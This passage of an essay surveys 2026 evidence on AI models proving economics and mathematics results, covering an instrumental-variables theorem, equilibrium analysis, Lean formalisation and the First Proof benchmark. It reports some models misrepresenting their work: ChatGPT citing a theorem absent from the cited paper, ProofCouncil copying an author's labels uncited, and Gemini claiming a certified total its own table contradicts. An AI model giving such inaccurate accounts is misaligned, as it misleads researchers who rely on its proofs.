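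Economists also care about the additional cases because laws and scholarships rarely affect everyone equally. The best-known tests for use with weak instruments assume that the effect is the same for everyone. When effects differ, those tests don't address the quantity that TSLS estimates. Other researchers had begun to develop tests that allow for different effects, but the earlier theorems about better estimators still assumed a constant effect.

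The new theorem is narrower than the old one in another respect. Andrews and Mikusheva covered the whole GMM family and many ways of measuring error, while Astra's theorem covers only TSLS and squared error. The stronger conclusion comes from looking at a more specific method, which the economists had chosen themselves.

The economists then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to expand the results into a full paper. The models wrote all of it, although the economists asked for some revisions and say they would have edited it further for clarity and style. They both carefully reviewed the proofs, and they link to a formalisation in Lean, so a computer has checked the argument too.

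Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but one assumption here is only an approximation. The theorem assumes that the estimated coefficients are exactly normally distributed, with a known covariance matrix (the table of how much they vary and how they move together). In practice, researchers have to estimate that matrix. The paper does not prove that the new estimators still dominate TSLS when the matrix is estimated, and the idealised result does not automatically carry over, because squared error has no upper limit.

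### Why moving the estimate towards zero helps

The simplest case shows where the improvement comes from. Take three instruments, and scale the data so that every estimated coefficient has independent noise with a variance of one. Call the estimated first stages $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and the estimated reduced forms $y_1, y_2, y_3$. TSLS is then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3}{Q}, \qquad Q = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$$

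$Q$ is the Wald statistic, which measures how far the estimated first stage is from zero compared with its noise. For given values of the $x$'s, the noise in the $y$'s gives $\hat\theta$ a variance of $1/Q$, which is 0.25 when $Q$ is 4 but 10 when $Q$ is 0.1.

One of the better estimators differs from TSLS only in that it divides by 1/2 instead of by $Q$ whenever $Q$ is below 1/2. Suppose the first stages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reduced forms are 1, −0.5 and 0.8. Then $Q$ is 0.29, the TSLS estimate is 1.41, and the new estimate is 0.82. With noise this large, the three first stages could easily have come out with the opposite signs, and TSLS would then have given −1.41.

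This helps even when the true effect is far from zero, though the reason is less obvious. If the true effect is 100, an estimate of zero misses by 100, but TSLS does even worse on average when $Q$ is this small. If the true first stage is also close to zero, the signs of the $x$'s are nearly random, so the TSLS estimate often has the wrong sign. If the true first stage is large, such a small observed one is a fluke, and dividing by it greatly overshoots the true effect.

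A little algebra covers everything in between. Suppose the effect is a constant $\theta$ and the true first stages are $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3$. Let $c = x_1\mu_1 + x_2\mu_2 + x_3\mu_3$, which measures how well the observed first stages line up with the true ones. Compare a sample with its mirror image, in which all three $x$'s have the opposite sign. Both have the same $Q$, and their odds are $e^{c}$ to $e^{-c}$. Averaged over the two, replacing TSLS with zero changes the expected squared error by

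$$\frac{2\theta^2 c\tanh c}{Q} - \frac{\theta^2c^2}{Q^2} - \frac{1}{Q} \;\le\; \frac{\theta^2c^2}{Q}\left(2 - \frac{1}{Q}\right) - \frac{1}{Q}$$

The first term on the left is what TSLS gains by tending to point in the right direction. The second reflects how far its average is from zero, and the third is noise. The inequality holds because $|\tanh c| \le |c|$. When $Q$ is at most 1/2, the bracket is zero or negative, so the error falls by at least $1/Q$ for every possible effect and first stage.

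Dividing by 1/2 moves the estimate only part of the way to zero, but that is enough to reduce the error. The squared error of a weighted average of two estimates, with weights that depend only on $Q$, can't exceed the same weighted average of their squared errors. The new estimator therefore has lower error than TSLS when $Q$ is below 1/2 and equals TSLS otherwise. Since $Q$ always has some chance of being below 1/2, the new estimator's overall error is lower whatever the true parameter values are.

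With three instruments, that chance is greatest when the true first stage is zero, where it is about 0.08. So the new estimator gives exactly the same answer as TSLS at least 92% of the time. Economists more often report an F statistic, which here is $Q$ divided by three. They traditionally start to worry when F is below 10, while the new estimator differs from TSLS only when F is below 1/6.

In more general cases, the estimator moves towards a bounded statistic instead of zero. In the textbook case, where the errors have the same variance for every observation, this statistic is the value that ordinary regression would approach in a large sample with weak instruments. When the instruments contain almost no information, the estimator therefore moves towards the answer the economist would have got without them.

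With heterogeneous effects, comparing a sample with its mirror image is no longer enough, because the average value of TSLS no longer depends on $c$ in the same simple way and some mirror-image pairs can favour TSLS. The proof therefore averages over every direction in which the three first stages could have pointed. In the simplest case, this gives the same threshold of 1/2.

The extension may have taken little extra work. Correlated noise can break the simple relationship with $c$ even when effects are constant, so a proof that covers every covariance matrix already needs something like the wider averaging. The finished proof never uses a constant effect. Much good generalisation consists of noticing that a proof doesn't need one of its assumptions, which takes skill but isn't the same as finding a second difficult proof.

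### How much the better estimators improve on TSLS

The gains are very small in practice. Andrews and Mikusheva report simulations based on 70 regressions from the *American Economic Review*, all with at least three instruments. With the coefficients set to their original estimates, the new estimators lowered mean squared error by less than 0.1% on average and by 3.7% at most. Averaging over the uncertainty in those coefficients raises the figures to less than 0.5% on average and 22% at most. Almost all of the improvement comes from the two regressions with the lowest Wald statistics, 19 and 25.

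The 70 regressions come from only two articles. Thirty have three instruments and the other forty have 21 or more. Those forty have weak instruments by the usual rule, with F statistics between 1.4 and 6.8. Their Wald statistics are still between about 50 and 400, because the Wald statistic is F multiplied by the number of instruments. The new estimators respond to the Wald statistic, so they almost never act on these regressions.

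The number of instruments also limits what any estimator of this kind could achieve. Even if the instruments have no effect on either schooling or wages, which is where the gains should be greatest, the largest possible reduction in variance falls quickly:

| Number of instruments | Largest possible reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.15% |

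These limits apply to estimators that dominate TSLS by shrinking it according to $Q$ alone, under the standard assumption that the errors have equal variance. So the theorem holds for 59 instruments but has no practical value there. The models' paper acknowledges in its abstract that the gains are negligible with many instruments.

The theorem is still new to econometricians, and a related result comes closer to identifying a common cause. When the instruments carry no information about schooling, every estimator that dominates TSLS must have the same average value, whatever the reduced form is after adjusting for its correlation with the first stage. Econometricians can therefore rule out many candidates before running a simulation.

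The models could not answer one follow-up question, which was to find a formula for an estimator that dominates TSLS and that no other estimator dominates. They proved only that such an estimator exists. The original theorem by Andrews and Mikusheva also proved existence without a formula. Andrews and Mikusheva plan to try again with later models, and particularly want to know whether that estimator would give larger gains in realistic data.

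### Did anyone ask for the wider result?

The case would be stronger evidence of research ability if Astra proposed the extension to heterogeneous effects by itself, but Andrews and Mikusheva do not say whether it did. They write that "the model could go further", which fits either possibility.

Their account gives mixed evidence on whether they asked Astra about heterogeneous effects. They do not list heterogeneous effects among their original aims, which were to remove the bounds and find an explicit estimator. But they mention posing follow-up questions, and two econometricians with a new theorem about instruments would naturally ask about heterogeneity. They did not publish their prompts or the model's replies, or report how many attempts Astra needed, how long it worked, or whether the general proof came before the simpler one. The case therefore shows that a model can extend a difficult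 result, but calling the extension unprompted generalisation would be a guess.

Whether the economists asked for the extension affects how far the case supports a comparison with a doctoral student, though it makes no difference to econometrics, as the theorem is the same either way. If they asked, the model proved a result in a direction they had chosen. If the model produced the extension unprompted, it had at least identified the natural next question in the field. That would be a good sign in a student, but a much smaller step than Straub's, because economists have discussed heterogeneous effects in this setting since the 1990s.

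Astra may also have had a useful clue. The earlier paper had been public since 2022, so the model could have known that TSLS was dominated under restrictions. It is easier to look for a proof when the statement is probably true. But Andrews and Mikusheva had the same clue, knew the problem better than almost anyone, and still didn't find the proof.

### Extensions on request across thousands of articles

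The replication study by Schwartz and colleagues gives a better idea than a single theorem can of how often models produce useful extensions. Their workflow extended 923 articles, about 21% of those it examined. They collected every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in five leading economics journals, including *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*.

An extension counted only if it was not already in the article and fit the article's goals and assumptions. A model can't get credit for suggesting an analysis that is already in the appendix, or for turning a paper about taxes into one about trade. But an extension can meet both requirements and still interest no one, and Schwartz and colleagues describe the suggestions only as "potentially useful".

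These extensions also differ from Astra's. Astra dropped the assumption that everyone has the same effect, while the workflow had to keep the original assumptions and find what else followed from them. For example, if an article estimated how a tax affected total employment, an allowed extension might use the same data and method to estimate the effect on young workers. Research assistants do a lot of this useful work, but it seldom shows that an assumption was unnecessary.

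The workflow has one sensible safeguard against errors. It first tries to reproduce the published results, which Schwartz and colleagues treat as a check that it has understood the original code and methods. A model that can't recover the published number has little chance of extending it properly. But a successful reproduction doesn't rule out a mistake in the new calculation, so 923 is best read as a count of suggestions that fit their articles, not of new findings that economists have accepted.

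The workflow's improvements to calculations suggest where its ideas come from. In 1,324 articles, it found what Schwartz and colleagues call a reformulation, which uses known mathematics to replace the original calculation with a better one, sometimes by substituting an exact formula for an approximation. In 308 articles, a reformulation improved performance more than tenfold. These improvements require knowing a fact from another field and seeing that it applies, but not what a theorist would call a new idea.

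If such extensions become easy to produce, readers may treat a published article as a starting point and ask a model for the version they need. In *Merging LLMs and economics research*, Cowen (2026) expects that in some cases the paper will eventually become less important. That would make the quality of the original estimates more important, because every extension inherits their weaknesses. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing a single unit, such as one person or firm, from the data. In 963 of them, about half, this changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

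The study and the TSLS case are not fully independent evidence, since Andrews is an author of both. Schwartz worked on the study as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results. The study is still under way, and its counts may change as the workflow improves.

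## How well do models analyse equilibrium in economic theory?

Astra's theorem about instruments concerned a statistical method. Most economic theory instead studies what happens when many people pursue their own interests at once, usually by finding and analysing equilibria. These are states in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, or in which markets clear. Much of the work is algebra, which models do well, but the algebra depends on earlier choices that no calculation can check.

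### The steps, in a market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision, the price is 100 minus their total output, and every unit costs 10 to make. Economists call this Cournot competition. This description covers the four things any such analysis must specify: the players (two firms), their choices (any output from zero upwards), their information (both know demand and costs) and their payoffs (profit).

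If the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$, firm 1 earns $(90 - q_1 - q_2)q_1$. For any given $q_2$, its profit is highest at

$$q_1 = \frac{90 - q_2}{2}$$

Economists call this the firm's best response. Firm 2's best response is the same with the labels swapped. The outputs are consistent when each is a best response to the other, which happens only when both firms produce 30. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 900. If either firm alone switched to 29 or 31, it would earn 899.

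The pair (30, 30) is a fixed point because putting it into the best-response formulas gives (30, 30) back. *Fixed Point Theorems* (Nachbar, 2022) explains that economists can treat many existence problems as fixed-point problems, including whether a Nash equilibrium (the kind found here) or a competitive equilibrium exists. Fixed-point theorems can then show that an equilibrium exists even when nobody can calculate it.

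With $n$ firms, each has $n-1$ rivals, so $q = (90 - (n-1)q)/2$ and each firm produces

$$q = \frac{90}{n+1}$$

Nine firms therefore produce 9 each at a price of 19. This is the only equilibrium. The best-response formula implies that any firm that produces must produce 90 minus total output, which is the same number for every firm. Every firm produces because the price is above 10.

Economists next examine how the equilibrium responds to change. If the unit cost rises from 10 to 13, the price rises from 40 to 42 with two firms, and from 19 to 21.70 with nine. Consumers bear more of the increase when there are more firms. Finally, economists assess welfare, often by total surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid for the product minus the cost of making it. Total surplus is 3,600 with two firms and 4,009.5 with nine, out of a possible 4,050.

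Extending the analysis from two firms to $n$ is routine. It changes one number in an equation the student has already solved, no firm drops out, and no second equilibrium appears. A model that produced this result unprompted would deserve little credit, especially since it is in the textbooks.

Unequal costs make the problem harder. If one firm's cost is 10 and the other's is 60, the same algebra gives a price of 56.67 and an output of −3.33 units for the high-cost firm. In the real equilibrium, that firm stays out and the other charges 55 as a monopolist. With many firms, the theorist has to work out which of them produce before calculating anything else.

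With a general demand curve, there is no formula to extend. There may be several equilibria or none, depending on the curve's shape and the firms' costs, so the theorist needs conditions that guarantee exactly one and plausibly hold in real markets. With free entry, the theorist also has to solve for the number of firms.

Economists solved the standard versions of these problems decades ago. A research-level result would have to go further, perhaps with a single condition on demand that determines both whether an equilibrium exists and what effects entry has when firms have different costs.

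### When the algebra is right and the economics is wrong

Suppose each firm has to pay 81 to enter the market. Firms keep entering until each firm's profit before this cost falls to 81, which happens at nine firms.

| Firms | Output each | Price | Total surplus | Surplus after entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 3,037.5 | 2,956.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 3,600 | 3,438 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 3,888 | 3,564 |
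| 9 | 9 | 19 | 4,009.5 | 3,280.5 |

A model that left out entry costs could correctly calculate that nine firms create more surplus than two, and recommend encouraging entry. Rechecking the algebra would not reveal the mistake. After subtracting entry costs, nine firms create less surplus than two, and four create the most.

Solving for an equilibrium also doesn't show that firms will reach it. They may not if each firm chooses its best response to what the others produced in the previous period. Under this rule, two firms that both start at 31 move to 29.5, then 30.25, and settle at the equilibrium of 30. Nine firms that all start at 10 move to 5 and then to 25, getting further from the equilibrium of 9 each time.

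The timing of decisions also matters. If one of two firms commits to its output first and the other sees it, they produce 45 and 22.5, and the price is 32.50 instead of 40, although demand and costs are unchanged. For this reason, the workflow in *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) always stops for the researcher to choose the equilibrium concept. A mistake in that choice would change the meaning of every later proposition.

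Zhu and colleagues compared their workflow, which has AI agents check each stage, with an ordinary request to the same model, Fable 5. In one of five tasks, which was about food labels, they falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. Without the checks, Fable 5 accepted the premise and built a monopoly model. In the workflow, an agent flagged the premise as false, the researcher agreed, and the workflow switched to a model with two competing firms. In that model, two-thirds of the shift towards healthier products disappeared once the firms could change their prices. Another agent caught a false claim that every informed consumer who switched products would gain from a simpler label.

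Two evaluators, one human and one AI, preferred the workflow's paper in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, on education and migration in China, they preferred the paper produced by an ordinary request. The workflow's paper had left out credit constraints and school quality to simplify the model, but it still contained serious formal errors. Gaps in proofs were the worst problem under both approaches, averaging 2.0 on a three-point severity scale with the workflow and 2.5 without it. These scores are only suggestive, because there were so few papers and the human evaluator knew the designers. The candy example is more convincing because anyone can check that the premise was false.

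### Can models find errors in published theory?

A different test is whether models can find mistakes in existing equilibrium arguments. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave models four published papers with known errors, all of which he had helped to identify or correct. Three of the papers are about asset bubbles, in which an asset's price exceeds the present value of its future dividends: Tirole (1985), Kocherlakota (1992), and Miao and Wang (2018). The fourth, Stachurski and Toda (2019), is about the distribution of wealth.

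Toda usually uploaded a paper, asked whether the proof of a named proposition was correct, and then challenged the answer, steering the AI model towards the flaw if necessary. For Miao and Wang's paper, he asked whether their economic model had a bubble by the standard definition.

| Paper | What was wrong | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole | The proposition is false | Defended the proof until Toda uploaded the correction | Conceded a gap when challenged, but built no valid counterexample | Endorsed the result, found the flaw after a specific challenge, then built a counterexample |
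| Kocherlakota | The result is true but its proof is faulty | Endorsed the proof, then conceded | Largely endorsed the proof, then conceded | Found the error at once and repaired the proof |
| Miao and Wang | The "bubble" is not one by the standard definition | Wrong at first | Right at once | Right at once |
| Stachurski and Toda | The proposition needs stronger assumptions | Endorsed the proof, then conceded | Endorsed the proof, then conceded | Found gaps at once |

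Toda used Gemini 3.5 Flash for the first three papers and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro for the last. On Tirole's paper, he also tried the free version of ChatGPT, which made basic mathematical mistakes, and Refine, a reviewing service that charges $50 per paper. Refine's first report missed the error, but after a long exchange the service produced a counterexample with some details missing.

Tirole's mistake is subtle. In part of the proof, he tries to show that certain economies have no equilibrium without a bubble. He supposes that such an equilibrium exists, notes that the value of a dividend-paying asset eventually becomes negligible, and concludes that the interest rate must approach the level it would have if the asset didn't exist. But the interest rate could rise without limit while capital shrinks to nothing. Gemini tried to close this gap by arguing that an economy that returns to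 its steady state from nearby must also return from far away, which is not true in general.

ChatGPT Pro first judged the result correct but the proof incomplete. Toda then asked why the interest rate had to converge, and the model agreed that convergence did not follow. After several more prompts, it gave a complete counterexample.

Kocherlakota's proof assumed that a quantity that never converges must keep changing by at least some fixed amount from one period to the next. The sequence $\sin(\sqrt{t})$ is a counterexample because it keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but ever more slowly. Gemini and Claude produced this example after Toda challenged them. ChatGPT Pro found a similar one in response to the first prompt and then proved the original proposition correctly. Toda considered its proof more elegant than the published correction, which he had co-written.

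Toda writes in the abstract that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". That is accurate for Tirole's paper, but ChatGPT Pro identified two other faulty proofs from a single prompt. Toda had helped by telling it which proposition to examine, and corrections to those proofs had been public since 2020 and 2023, so it may have seen them in training. Still, the broad claim that models can't find errors on their own rests mostly on Tirole's paper.

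ChatGPT Pro noticed missing steps in Tirole's proof but assumed that the conclusion was right. Economists had done the same for four decades, even though the paper has more than 2,000 citations. Toda also counted ten referees and advisers who had assessed his paper with Stachurski, and none seemed to have read the proofs. Most strong doctoral students would probably have missed Tirole's error too, so missing it does not put the model below their standard. Toda concludes that a competent person using a frontier model would probably outperform a typical referee.

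He took the most care over contamination with Tirole's paper. He ran ChatGPT Pro on it on 29 May 2026, the same month that *Econometrica* published his correction with Ngoc-Sang Pham, and switched off memory and web search. However, a working-paper version had been online since July 2025. The model's counterexample differed from the published one, though not entirely. Its production function, which gives output from capital $k$, was

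$$f(k) = \frac{A}{\gamma}\,k\,[\log(1/k)]^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives a function that behaves like the published $Ak\log(1+1/k)$ when capital is scarce. Toda found this similarity remarkable. The problem may naturally lead to functions of this kind, but the model may also have seen the working paper.

Toda tested no correct papers, so his results don't measure how often the models would report an error that isn't there. The companies have since replaced all of these models. *The Economist* was still relying on the June results when it cited the experiments in November, in the passage Cowen quotes, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models.

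### A comparison with a first-year student

Sara Fish, a doctoral student at Harvard, compared a model with her own earlier work. In *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, as described by Fish (2026), a planner chooses which public goods to offer, and each person uses their favourite. A menu is stable if each good on it has at least $t$ users and fewer than $u$ people would switch to any given good left off it. The question is whether a stable menu exists.

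Suppose nine people choose among goods A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, three B, C, A, and three C, A, B. With $t = 4$, offering only A is stable if $u = 7$, because only six people would switch to C. If $u = 6$, no menu is stable. If the planner offers a single good, six people would switch to another, and if the planner offers two, one of them has only three users. Fish and her co-authors wanted to know how large $u$ must be relative to $t$ to guarantee that a stable menu exists. They had a complete answer for up to six goods, but only upper and lower bounds for seven or more.

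Fish asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve the bounds. All ten attempts at the lower bound succeeded by extending a construction from her paper. All ten attempts at the upper bound technically succeeded too, but eight of the improvements were nearly trivial. In four of those eight, the model restored a term that had been rounded away in the paper to make the theorem tidier. One attempt used a new technique and reduced the upper bound on $(u-1)/(t-1)$ from $g-2$ to roughly $g/2 + \log_2(g+1)$, where $g$ is the number of goods. With 30 goods, the bound falls from 28 to about 20. Fish had given this attempt hints about promising directions, and she suspects they made the model more ambitious.

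To compare the model with a student, Fish asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve on an unpublished manuscript that her two senior co-authors had written before she joined them as a first-year doctoral student. She then compared the results with the paper the three had eventually written. The model did slightly worse than she had, though she calls her advantage fragile. The comparison covers only one problem and one student, who had two experienced co-authors. Even so, it is the most direct evidence here on the doctoral-student standard, and it puts a leading model of spring 2026 close to a good first-year student, not a strong late-stage one. The model would compare less well if one counted only its typical attempts at the upper bound.

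### Checking what a model claims

A model can write an equilibrium argument much faster than anyone can check it. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tested which kinds of checking help by giving the same problem to three setups built around Claude Opus 4.8. In the simplest, Claude wrote a careful proof by itself. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's proposals, while Koren judged the objections and simulations tested the claims. The most elaborate setup divided the work among several agents and required a reviewing agent to approve each part.

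The problem came from a model of university grading by Joshua Gans and Scott Kominers. In one part of it, instructors attract students by giving generous grades. An instructor whose course $c$ has average grade $G_c$ receives

$$U_c = \alpha G_c + \beta \log s_c - \frac{\xi}{2}(G_c - G_0)^2$$

Here $s_c$ is the course's share of enrolment and $G_0$ is the professional standard. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\xi$ measure how much instructors like giving high grades, how much they value enrolment and how much they dislike departing from the standard. Raising the average grade slightly increases $\log s_c$ at a rate of $\eta(1-s_c)$, where $\eta$ is how strongly students respond to grades. In a symmetric equilibrium with $m$ courses, each course has a share of $1/m$, so setting the derivative to zero gives

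$$G = G_0 + \frac{\alpha}{\xi} + \frac{\beta\eta(1-1/m)}{\xi}$$

The last term is grade inflation caused by competition. It benefits no instructor, because everyone inflates equally and the shares stay the same. Claude and Codex proposed a payment that exactly cancels the $\beta \log s_c$ term. Each instructor then does best by choosing $G_0 + \alpha/\xi$, whatever the others do.

Checks by Codex and the simulations removed three false claims from this work. Claude had claimed that the payments could sum to zero, so the university would not need to fund them. Codex proved that no smooth payment rule of this kind could do that. Claude had also claimed that a method of adjusting grades was neutral in every sample, when it was neutral only on average, and that neutrality required a special construction, when the ordinary method already achieved it.

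In the multi-agent project, Koren ruled out monetary payments. The agents wrongly claimed that an equilibrium always existed. A reviewing agent found a counterexample with two instructors, each of whom always gained by grading a little less accurately. The claim became true once the agents limited the instructors' choices. The reviewer also rejected a scheme for rewarding honest grading, because an instructor who always reported the same number scored higher (−1.130) than an honest one (−1.348).

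Claude working alone produced the most polished paper, with the least checking. None of the setups produced exactly the kind of mechanism Koren had requested, and such a mechanism may not exist. Koren tested only one problem and warns that the mathematics remains unverified, so the errors show that adversarial checking can help, but not how much it misses. The payment scheme also has an economic weakness that checking the proofs would not reveal, since universities do not normally pay or charge instructors according to the grades they give.

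The multi-agent project may be the closest published case of a model producing an equilibrium result without being asked. Koren had requested an incentive mechanism, and the agents also proved that the combined game between students and instructors has an equilibrium and that some goals are impossible without money. But a human had to approve the project's goals before work began, so the agents did not pursue these results entirely on their own initiative. No published account seems to show a model characterising an equilibrium (describing exactly what it looks like and when it holds) without being asked.

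### What Lean can check in economics

Lean gives a much stronger guarantee than a second model can. Two separate projects, both called EconCSLib, are making Lean easier to use in economic theory. The one in Garg (2026), *EconCSLib*, starts from individual papers. An AI agent extracts a paper's definitions and theorems, translates them into Lean, and writes proofs for Lean to check. A person then needs to read only the Lean statements, however long the proofs are. To help that person, a model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics, and another model compares the result with the original.

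By July 2026, Garg had fully formalised 20 papers in this way, 14 of them his own, in a library of nearly a million lines of Lean. The agents found unstated assumptions but no fatal mistakes. Some true theorems had incorrect proofs, so the agents wrote new ones. At standard prices, the computation for the first 13 papers and part of about five others would have cost around $16,000. Two papers each took well over 100,000 lines, partly because their equilibrium conditions allow a negligible share of people to behave differently, which is awkward to state in Lean.

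Lean can't check whether a translation matches what the economist meant. In the market with unit costs of 10 and 60, suppose the translation allows firms to choose negative outputs. Outputs of 46.67 and −3.33 are then an equilibrium, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Garg reports that most errors occur in translation, and that people had checked only a small part of the translated statements.

The other project, *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), relies more on people to supervise the definitions. Its basic definition of a game contains only the players' possible strategies and payoffs. Extra assumptions, such as a finite number of strategies, appear only in theorems that need them, so readers can see what each result depends on. The library already includes important fixed-point theorems, but proofs that market equilibria exist are still targets. It also states open problems in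 Lean, which gives AI systems a precise goal and lets Lean check what they produce.

Formal checking can also uncover gaps in famous work. Fortune reports that software from the company Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate in economics, had stated but never proved. The assumption may still be correct, but the colleagues Kominers asked about it had taken for granted that Aumann knew it was true. ChatGPT Pro, by contrast, did not find the weak step in Tirole's proposition until Toda pointed to it.

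### Searching over assumptions as well as proofs

Ortoleva thinks AI models can help theorists most in deciding what to prove. In the lectures summarised by Markus' Academy, he likens the theorist's repeated adjustment of assumptions and proofs to the search for a fixed point. Frontier AI models can reliably prove the results in a typical economist's model, he says, but those results may not be worth publishing. He recommends asking an AI model to attack a claim, or to find an assumption that would rescue a false one. He considers sketching the most underused application. A theorist with a vague intuition might ask for three minimal economic models that capture it, what is fragile in each, and which theorem would be worth proving.

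This could save weeks or waste them. Ortoleva warns that users who know less about the subject run a greater risk of following a model down a fruitless path. Sandomirskiy adds that a session should never be used to check its own output, and suggests using separate sessions to write a proof, check it and settle disagreements.

Diana Weinhold, an applied economist at the London School of Economics, deliberately took the risk of relying on proofs she could not check herself, as she had no training in the mathematics her problem required. In *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* (Weinhold, 2026), she describes passing messages between ChatGPT 5.4 Pro, which wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which checked them and explained them in economic terms. The exchange ran for 40 to 50 rounds over about two weeks. She later used Gemini 3.1 Pro and fresh ChatGPT sessions as hostile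 reviewers.

Weinhold's problem concerns a conservation agency that buys land while a farmer competes for it. The usual advice is to buy the land with the most ecological value per dollar. But land may be cheap because the farmer doesn't want it, in which case the agency is protecting land that was never in danger. Simulations suggested that the agency would often do better to ignore cost and buy the most ecologically valuable land it could afford. Weinhold wanted to prove this for large numbers of parcels.

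Weinhold's economic knowledge shaped the proofs in ways she did not foresee. She remarked that the two buying rules "shop in different aisles". Claude formalised this, and ChatGPT proved it as a lemma showing that the rules begin with separate groups of parcels. Later, a reviewing session found a counterexample to the proof in which the farmer removed a cheap parcel. Weinhold replied that the farmer would never do that, because in her model he always takes the best farmland first, and this led to a five-line repair. Gemini once reported that it had certified a total of 1.472, but the figures in its own table added up to 1.204.

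The reviews eventually led to a better approach. An earlier proof had guaranteed an advantage of only 0.003 for buying by value, compared with about 0.29 in the simulations. It had assumed that the farmer's purchases did as much damage as possible. In a new session, ChatGPT instead tracked how the pool of land changes over time, and raised the guaranteed advantage to 0.214.

No human mathematician had reviewed either theorem when Weinhold wrote her account in April 2026, so they are weaker evidence than a Lean proof would be. Their economic scope is also limited, because the farmer always follows the same simple rule and never adapts to the agency's strategy. The theorems compare two ways of buying land before a predictable rival does. An equilibrium analysis would also have to account for how the farmer would respond after working out the agency's rule.

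## How hard are the proofs and calculations that models now complete?

Weinhold's theorems are unreviewed, so it is hard to say how much the models achieved in them. Other work from 2026 avoids this difficulty by using problems whose answers experts already know or a computer can verify. Results on such problems were mixed in February, but by November they included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

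### First Proof

In First Proof, mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The first round began in February 2026, when the organisers put ten questions online and let anyone try them for a week. They did not grade the answers or check how much human help the AI systems had received. OpenAI believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). But for some problems, OpenAI had used human judgement to pick the best of "a few attempts", and nobody can say how often its model would succeed without knowing the exact number of attempts.

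In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter second round. They ran every system themselves, starting on 28 May. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. It could fetch papers from the internet but could call only publicly available models. Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning the referee would trust an expert to fix any error without a second review.

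The way the problems were selected made them somewhat harder for AI than a random sample. In April the contributors had tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten.

The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It passed six of the ten problems and returned nothing for a seventh because OpenAI's service kept failing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem by itself, so six or seven out of ten is a fair summary. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the same range but attributes it to borderline grades. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed five problems for $117, and a harness from UCLA passed the same five for $4,799. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and solved two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had missed. A Princeton harness, which had technical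 faults during the run, passed one.

Before the test, the contributors wrote down how hard they thought each problem was:

| Field | Contributors' estimate of difficulty | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| Discrete geometry | Quick for a good graduate student who knows an earlier proof, otherwise perhaps years | 3 |
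| Algebraic combinatorics | Fairly short once one knows a trick | 3 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months for two people | 2 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks for a team | 1 |
| Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| Matroid theory | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year student | 0 |

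These estimates are a poor guide to what the AI systems could do. Two contributors described their problems as suitable for an advanced doctoral student, and no system passed on either. The referees thought some of the attempts might be repairable, but one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's attempt at the problem on von Neumann algebras. Yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for $11, proved a result in lattice theory that had taken two mathematicians months. The mathematicians spent part of that time working out which statement they could prove, whereas ChatGPT was given the statement.

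Even the contributors did not always have a complete answer. The probability problem can be stated in terms of tossing coins whose weights add up to one, where each coin lands heads with probability $p$. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which the total weight of the heads is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights. With three equal coins and $p = 0.4$, at least two must land heads, which has probability only 0.352, so 0.4 fails. Mathematicians suspect that every value up to 1/3 works, but the contributors had proved this only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, which other mathematicians had already proved, and for 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on, which appears to be new. It missed the link to a famous conjecture on which the contributors' proof depends.

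The systems did best when the literature contained a similar argument. Three of them solved the geometry problem by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem. ProofCouncil copied even his labels without citing him, which would probably have led a journal to reject the paper. ProofCouncil did better on the stochastic equations problem, where it found a new approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had.

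When the systems failed, they often wrote out the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hard one. On the metric geometry problem, contributed by Larry Guth, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper of Guth's. The paper does not contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. An expert in the field would notice this quickly, but a student relying on ChatGPT might not.

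### Calculations in theoretical physics

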